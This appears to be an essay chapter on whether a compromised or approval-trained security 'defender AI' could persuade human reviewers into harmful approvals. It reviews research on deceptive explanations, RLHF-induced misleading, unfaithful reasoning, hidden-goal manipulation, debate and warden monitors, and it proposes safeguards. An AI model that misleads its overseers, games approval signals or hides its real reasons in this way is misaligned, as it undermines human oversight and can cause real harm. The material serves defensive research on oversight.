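A company can test whether any of this works on its own staff. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends sending reviewers proposals that contain a serious mistake, to see whether anyone notices, and blocking those proposals before they take effect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds regular practice at doing the task without the machine, and timed drills in stopping it. If some of the drills happen at 2:40 in the morning, the results would supply H and P for the company's own alerts.

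## Whether a persuasive system could exploit reviewers

A drill with a planted mistake tests whether reviewers notice an error when nothing is trying to deceive them, so it is a fair test for a defender AI that makes an honest error. For example, the AI might confuse a new backup provider with an attacker. Its three-sentence explanation would be misleading, but it would name the address that caused the confusion, so an engineer who remembers the provider could see what went wrong.

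A defender AI can also be wrong because its training rewarded approval. If the company retrains the model on its engineers' past decisions and counts every approval as a success, the wording that won approval becomes more common in later alerts, whether or not the approved action was right. This happens even if nobody intends to mislead the engineers.

The worst case would be a defender AI that an attacker has compromised, or one that pursues its own aims. An attacker controlling the AI might want to cut off a healthy server, and the AI's three-sentence explanation would then serve only to get the engineer to approve it.

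If a system is trained to seek approval or controlled by an attacker, its rationales are designed to pass review. Reviewers therefore most need a veto when the rationale is least trustworthy. Suppose, for illustration, that one recommendation in 100 is wrong, and that an honest system writes a convincing rationale for 90% of its right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. A recommendation with a weak rationale then has about a 4% chance of being wrong, compared with 1% overall, so a weak rationale is a useful warning. If training raises the 60% to 90%, a recommendation with a weak rationale has the same 1% chance of being wrong as any other, and the engineer loses that warning.

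A good track record is also less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker would choose the errors that do the most damage. Suppose the ordinary error rate is 1%, there is one chance in 1,000 that an attacker controls the defender AI, and half of its alerts would then be harmful. The risk of an attack adds only 0.05 percentage points to the error rate. But if each of the attacker's errors does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, that risk accounts for five times as much expected harm as all the ordinary mistakes together.

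The argument that a persuasive system could exploit reviewers has four premises: false explanations persuade about as well as honest ones, training on human approval can raise approval without raising correctness, current systems are persuasive enough to matter, and a system's stated reasons can differ from the ones that drove its decision. Each premise has some evidence, but it is harder to say whether together they create a risk on a veto screen.

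### False explanations

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 Americans rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI gave a verdict and participants could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also read a short explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

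A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72. The mole trial showed the same pattern.

The claim in the title, that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones, has weaker support. People changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations, by 0.29 to 0.40 points, but the researchers had not planned this comparison. It may also understate how convincing honest explanations are, because someone whose first rating was about right has little room to change it when the AI confirms it.

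People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected against deceptive explanations. People who rated themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. But people believed false headlines less (by 0.35 points, p = 0.02) when the explanation would not have supported the verdict even if it were true.

In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), more than 200 people reported nearly identical trust in misleading explanations of wrong answers and honest explanations of right ones. Older and highly educated participants were more sceptical. Participants were more vulnerable to misleading explanations on medical and business questions than on mathematics and law, where they could presumably follow the logic themselves. Their trust depended mainly on the current explanation and carried over little between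 tasks, although catching several misleading explanations gradually lowered it.

Neither experiment shows that an intention to deceive makes text more persuasive. GPT-3 completed the sentence "This is TRUE because" about a false headline, much as GPT-4V explained a wrong mole diagnosis that another program had made. There is good evidence that ordinary explanatory prose can persuade lay readers of a false conclusion. A system with aims of its own would not need to be unusually persuasive, because it could choose which false conclusion to support.

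### Training that rewards approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is adjusted to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters miss certain mistakes, this process does not train the model to avoid them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models learn to mislead reviewers under ordinary training, with no instruction to deceive. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. For the first, they tried two training signals, one that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and one that imitated general ratings of chatbots. They rewarded the second for programs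 that passed the two simplest tests, because student programmers in a pilot study checked code in much the same way.

Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
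|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more correct. If their share of correct outputs stayed exactly the same, the table also shows how reviewers' mistakes changed. Approving more wrong outputs raises both approvals and errors, while rejecting more right ones lowers approvals and raises errors. The rise in wrong outputs approved is therefore half the sum of the changes in approvals and errors, and the rise in right outputs rejected is half the difference (errors minus approvals). Out of 100 outputs, reviewers approved about 11, 8 and 14 more wrong ones in the three setups. They rejected about five more right ones in the first setup, one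 fewer in the second and no more in the third.

In most trials of ordinary explanations, c rose and d′ hardly moved. Here, reviewers approved many more wrong outputs and almost no more right ones, so d′ fell. The training had made mistakes harder to recognise, and reviewers could not fix that just by being more suspicious.

Wen and colleagues read the outputs to find out why. Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer, and reviewers noticed. Training removed many of these contradictions, which are among the few warning signs a reviewer can spot in seconds. It also made the model's evidence, which was sometimes invented, look more convincing.

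The reviewers had the passage on screen and could in principle have checked the arguments against it. But they had only three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which takes about a quarter of an hour to read.

The flawed reward signal seems to have been the cause. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. A company can do the same with a defender AI, without taking more of reviewers' time, by training it on what later proved true about each alert and never on whether an engineer approved it.

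These models had about seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the study can't show how large the effect is in today's systems. Evidence from later models is mostly about flattery. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues in which human raters tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs, so training on their preferences sometimes traded truth for agreement. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. An alert gives a model no engineer's opinion to agree with, but the GPT-4o case shows that approval-seeking can get past a large developer's own checks.

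Approval-seeking might also lead to broader misbehavior. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained on 80 tasks with exploitable scoring later misbehaved in settings far from those tasks. Yet the two problems may need different detectors. Wen and colleagues tried a method that reads a model's internal activity and had caught deliberately planted deception almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on their own approval-trained model.

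### How strongly current systems persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held text conversations with either a person or one of several leading AI models. In the first three, the persuader tried to change their opinion on a British policy question. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

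The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' performance. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

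Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more factual claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims. People's suspicion that a partner had "lied or made things up" was nearly unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (r = 0.05).

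In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues used a quiz in which people earned money for right answers. Quiz answers, unlike opinions, can be marked right or wrong, so the study could test whether persuasion caused mistakes. The AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than people who were paid to persuade. It raised quiz-takers' accuracy when it argued for right answers and lowered it when it argued for wrong ones, although its influence faded over repeated interactions.

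Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied repeated exposure more closely. Students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for an assigned answer. The instructions warned students that the AI might not always be correct. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The AI always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with it, while others saw a single line stating its answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

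| AI's record on the first four questions | Told the correct answers? | After a conversation | After a single line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| Always right | No | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong | No | 48% | 16% |

Students who learned the correct answer after each question relied far less on an AI that kept answering incorrectly. Without that feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference to how much students relied on it. Reviewers of a defender AI rarely get prompt feedback, so their situation is closer to that of the students who got none.

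Students' prior knowledge also mattered. In the first two experiments, students first discussed a question they felt sure about. Those who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.8. On the questions they had been least sure of, they followed wrong answers at least as often as right ones (82% against 76% in the first experiment), so they showed no ability to tell the two apart.

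Students could tell that an adviser was bad, but not why. After the first experiment, those whose adviser had always been wrong rated "it made errors" at 5.7 out of 7 and "it was instructed to mislead" at 5.9. An engineer who catches a false alert would probably be no better at telling a mistake from sabotage, yet the right response depends on which it was. She should veto the action if it was a mistake and take the defender AI offline if it was sabotage.

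### Stated reasons and actual reasons

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A common test adds a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches its answer to B, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

A model's explanation often leaves out a hint that influenced its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an Anthropic study which found that models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time. In the paper's own analysis of open-weight models, keywords referring to the hint appeared in 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Keywords are a crude measure, but the gap is large, and the final answer is the part that resembles an alert shown to a reviewer.

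Some papers dispute the claim that models' stated reasoning is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. That seems right in principle, since no short account includes every influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites tests in which models trained to reason before answering were substantially more faithful than other models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer.

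This last condition matters for an alert. If the defender AI decides first and then writes its three sentences, it doesn't need them to reach the decision, so they don't have to give its real reasons. If text that an intruder left in a log influenced the decision, the sentences might mention the login and the address but not that text, just as the models didn't mention the professor.

Unfaithful reasons may do little harm when a defender AI is honestly mistaken because, as Fok and Weld argue, the reviewer mainly needs to check the recommendation itself. If the server really has an intruder, isolating it may be sensible whatever prompted the alert. Unfaithful reasons are more serious when the system is compromised, because it can state only true facts while selecting them to serve a reason it doesn't disclose.

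### From persuasion to a veto screen

Most differences between the persuasion experiments and a veto make the experiments poor guides to a short alert. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, a typical conversation included six AI replies of 294 words each, or about 1,800 words over 14 minutes, while the defender AI has 45 words. If AI persuades better than people because it writes more, the defender AI would lose most of that advantage, though an AI held to human length still persuaded as well as a coached debate champion. The earlier trials of short rationales are better evidence about the alert, and in Marusich and colleagues' trial, more persuasive wording did not increase agreement further.

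A chat window on the alert would let the engineer ask questions, but it may not be a safeguard. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversations averaged 1.2 minutes, which would fit within a 90-second window, and afterwards students adopted the AI's answer to the last question 79% of the time. If the company lets reviewers ask questions, they should probably query the records rather than the system requesting approval.

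Where silence counts as consent, the danger is greater than the experiments suggest, because a harmful system doesn't have to persuade anyone. The company should therefore keep the default, the length of the window and the list of people who receive the alert in settings that the defender AI can't change.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the engineer's situation. In a preregistered experiment, 120 people made four decisions with help from an AI, and in two of the four the AI had a hidden goal. In one scenario, participants set up a website with a coding agent that tried to gain access to their whole home directory, where a user's personal files are kept. The others concerned hiring, investing and business strategy. Without any safeguard, 65.4% of decisions matched the AI's hidden goal.

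Some of those people would have made the same choice anyway, and no group decided without an AI, so the true influence is smaller than 65.4%. The conversations also lasted nine to eleven turns. Still, the experiment shows that persuasion can affect approvals as well as opinions. Researchers have also observed AI systems misleading the people who check their work, both when instructed to and after ordinary training.

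No published study appears to have measured how reviewers respond to a deliberately persuasive defender AI under a veto deadline. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tests manipulation with real stakes in three countries, but its domains are public policy, finance and health. The claim that a defender AI could talk an engineer into a harmful action is therefore an inference. It is reasonable if the engineer can't check anything, but weaker if they can.

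### Hearing the other side

A second system could help protect a reviewer from a persuasive but misleading one by arguing against it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two language models argue for opposing answers over several rounds. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

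The evidence that debate and other forms of AI assistance help judges depends on what they are compared with. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in an experiment by Khan and colleagues, and an earlier one by Michael and colleagues, debate beat "consultancy", in which a single AI argues its case to the judge. The consultant in those experiments argued for the right answer only half the time. *Confirmation bias* tested other forms of assistance against open consultation, in which a strong model chose its own answer and was usually right. Neither of its two studies found an overall benefit. It also reports no known public test in which such a method beat open consultation with a modern frontier model.

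These results are compatible and correspond to different kinds of defender AI. A consultant that must argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong, resembles a compromised system, while a strong model that picks its own answer resembles an honest one. Debate seems to help against a compromised system and add little with an honest one, but the engineer doesn't know which kind she has.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) adds some evidence that a persuasive system could mislead reviewers. People judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single consultant. When the consultant disagreed with people's initial beliefs, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Among those who held mainstream scientific views, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%, so the consultant talked many of them out of correct beliefs.

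In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges assessing ten scientific and technological discoveries improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028). These figures compare the same people's answers before and after the debate, so some of the gain may have come from learning about the topic, which a single honest adviser could also have taught them. Weaker AI models did not correct their judgments through debate, which matters to anyone who wants to replace a hurried engineer with a small automatic judge.

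Debate needs a second system that the attacker doesn't control and that has its own access to the records. Two copies of one model, like the two verdicts in the used-car trial, could share a blind spot or be compromised in the same way. There is also time for only one round, because reading a 45-word statement from each side takes about 22 of the engineer's 30 spare seconds. If one alert in 100 is wrong, the opposing system would argue against a correct recommendation in the other 99 debates, and reviewers would soon learn to ignore it.

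The systems could instead debate before the alert goes out. The alert could then show one extra record, such as a backup contract that lists the suspicious address, only when the opposing system found a specific objection. Reading it would take the engineer a few seconds, and an objection would be informative because most alerts wouldn't have one. Nobody seems to have tested this with human reviewers.

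### What the reviewer already knows and can check

Expert knowledge is the defence that takes the least time. Students had a d′ of 0.8 on questions they felt sure about and zero on questions they were unsure of. This is cleaner evidence than the physicians' resistance to wrong advice in the dermatology trial, because the same people faced the same kind of persuader in both cases.

But this protects only a reviewer who knows the case, and the night-shift colleague doesn't. Even strong knowledge doesn't always protect a reviewer. Nearly half of the students gave up an answer they were almost certain of after talking with an AI that had been wrong four times in a row. The company could send each alert to whoever knows the server best, but at 2:40 in the morning that may make a reply less likely.

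Independent records work for reviewers who lack that knowledge. A link to the original record is not enough if the defender AI may be compromised. The AI must not be able to edit the records, and something else must choose which ones appear. Having the AI look up the administrator's travel dates before it sends the alert saves time if the AI is working as intended, but a compromised one could leave the dates out. Instead, whenever the AI proposes isolating a server, a separate program could show the reviewer the same few records, such as the login history, the administrator's calendar and the list of approved providers.

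If the records are shown side by side, an engineer might compare them in the 30 seconds she has. This would catch an alert that contradicts the records, but not one that fits them all and proposes the wrong remedy.

### A second system that warns the reviewer

Wachowiak and colleagues tested a different kind of helper, a second AI called a warden. It reads the conversation and privately warns the user when it detects possible manipulation, but it can't block anything. With the warden present, the share of decisions that matched the other AI's hidden goal fell from 65.4% to 30.4%. In the file permission scenario, the share fell by 39 percentage points. The smallest drop, 19 points in the hiring scenario, was not statistically significant.

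The warden also raised false suspicions. When the AI was honest, people with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often. If the same effects held for a defender AI and one alert in 100 were harmful, the warnings would be worthwhile only if a wrong approval did more than about 24 times as much harm as a needless veto. If one in 1,000 were harmful, the ratio would have to exceed about 245. That would rule out a warden for decisions about isolating a test machine, but perhaps not for decisions that could shut down a hospital's records on an attacker's behalf.

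In the file scenario, users who doubted an honest agent rarely refused outright and usually offered something narrower, such as uploading a single file. The engineer could do the same if her screen had a button for a smaller step. A false warning would then delay the full countermeasure without stopping it.

A warden doesn't have to be as capable as the system it monitors. The human experiment used an older, weaker model as the warden than as the AI with the hidden goal. In simulations where language models played the users, much weaker wardens still cut successful manipulation by 21 points on average. This seems to conflict with the finding that weaker AI models did not benefit from debates when acting as judges, but flagging possible manipulation may be easier than deciding who is right.

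A one-sentence warning takes about four seconds to read, so it would fit the window. But the warden in the experiment had many turns of conversation in which to detect pressure, and three calm sentences may contain no trace of manipulation. A warden for a defender AI would have to compare the alert with the records, which would make it more like the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to track an agent's files.

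The company could also give the defender AI less room to persuade. The system could fill in a fixed form with the server, the proposed action and the records it relied on, and a separate program could turn the form into a standard sentence. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, a single line naming the wrong answer changed 17% of minds, compared with 42% for a conversation. The form would also remove the bad logic and contradictions that sometimes expose a false account, and a reviewer who trusts the system could still approve a harmful action. But the form adds no reading time, and it works the same way whether the system is mistaken, trained to please or under an attacker's control.
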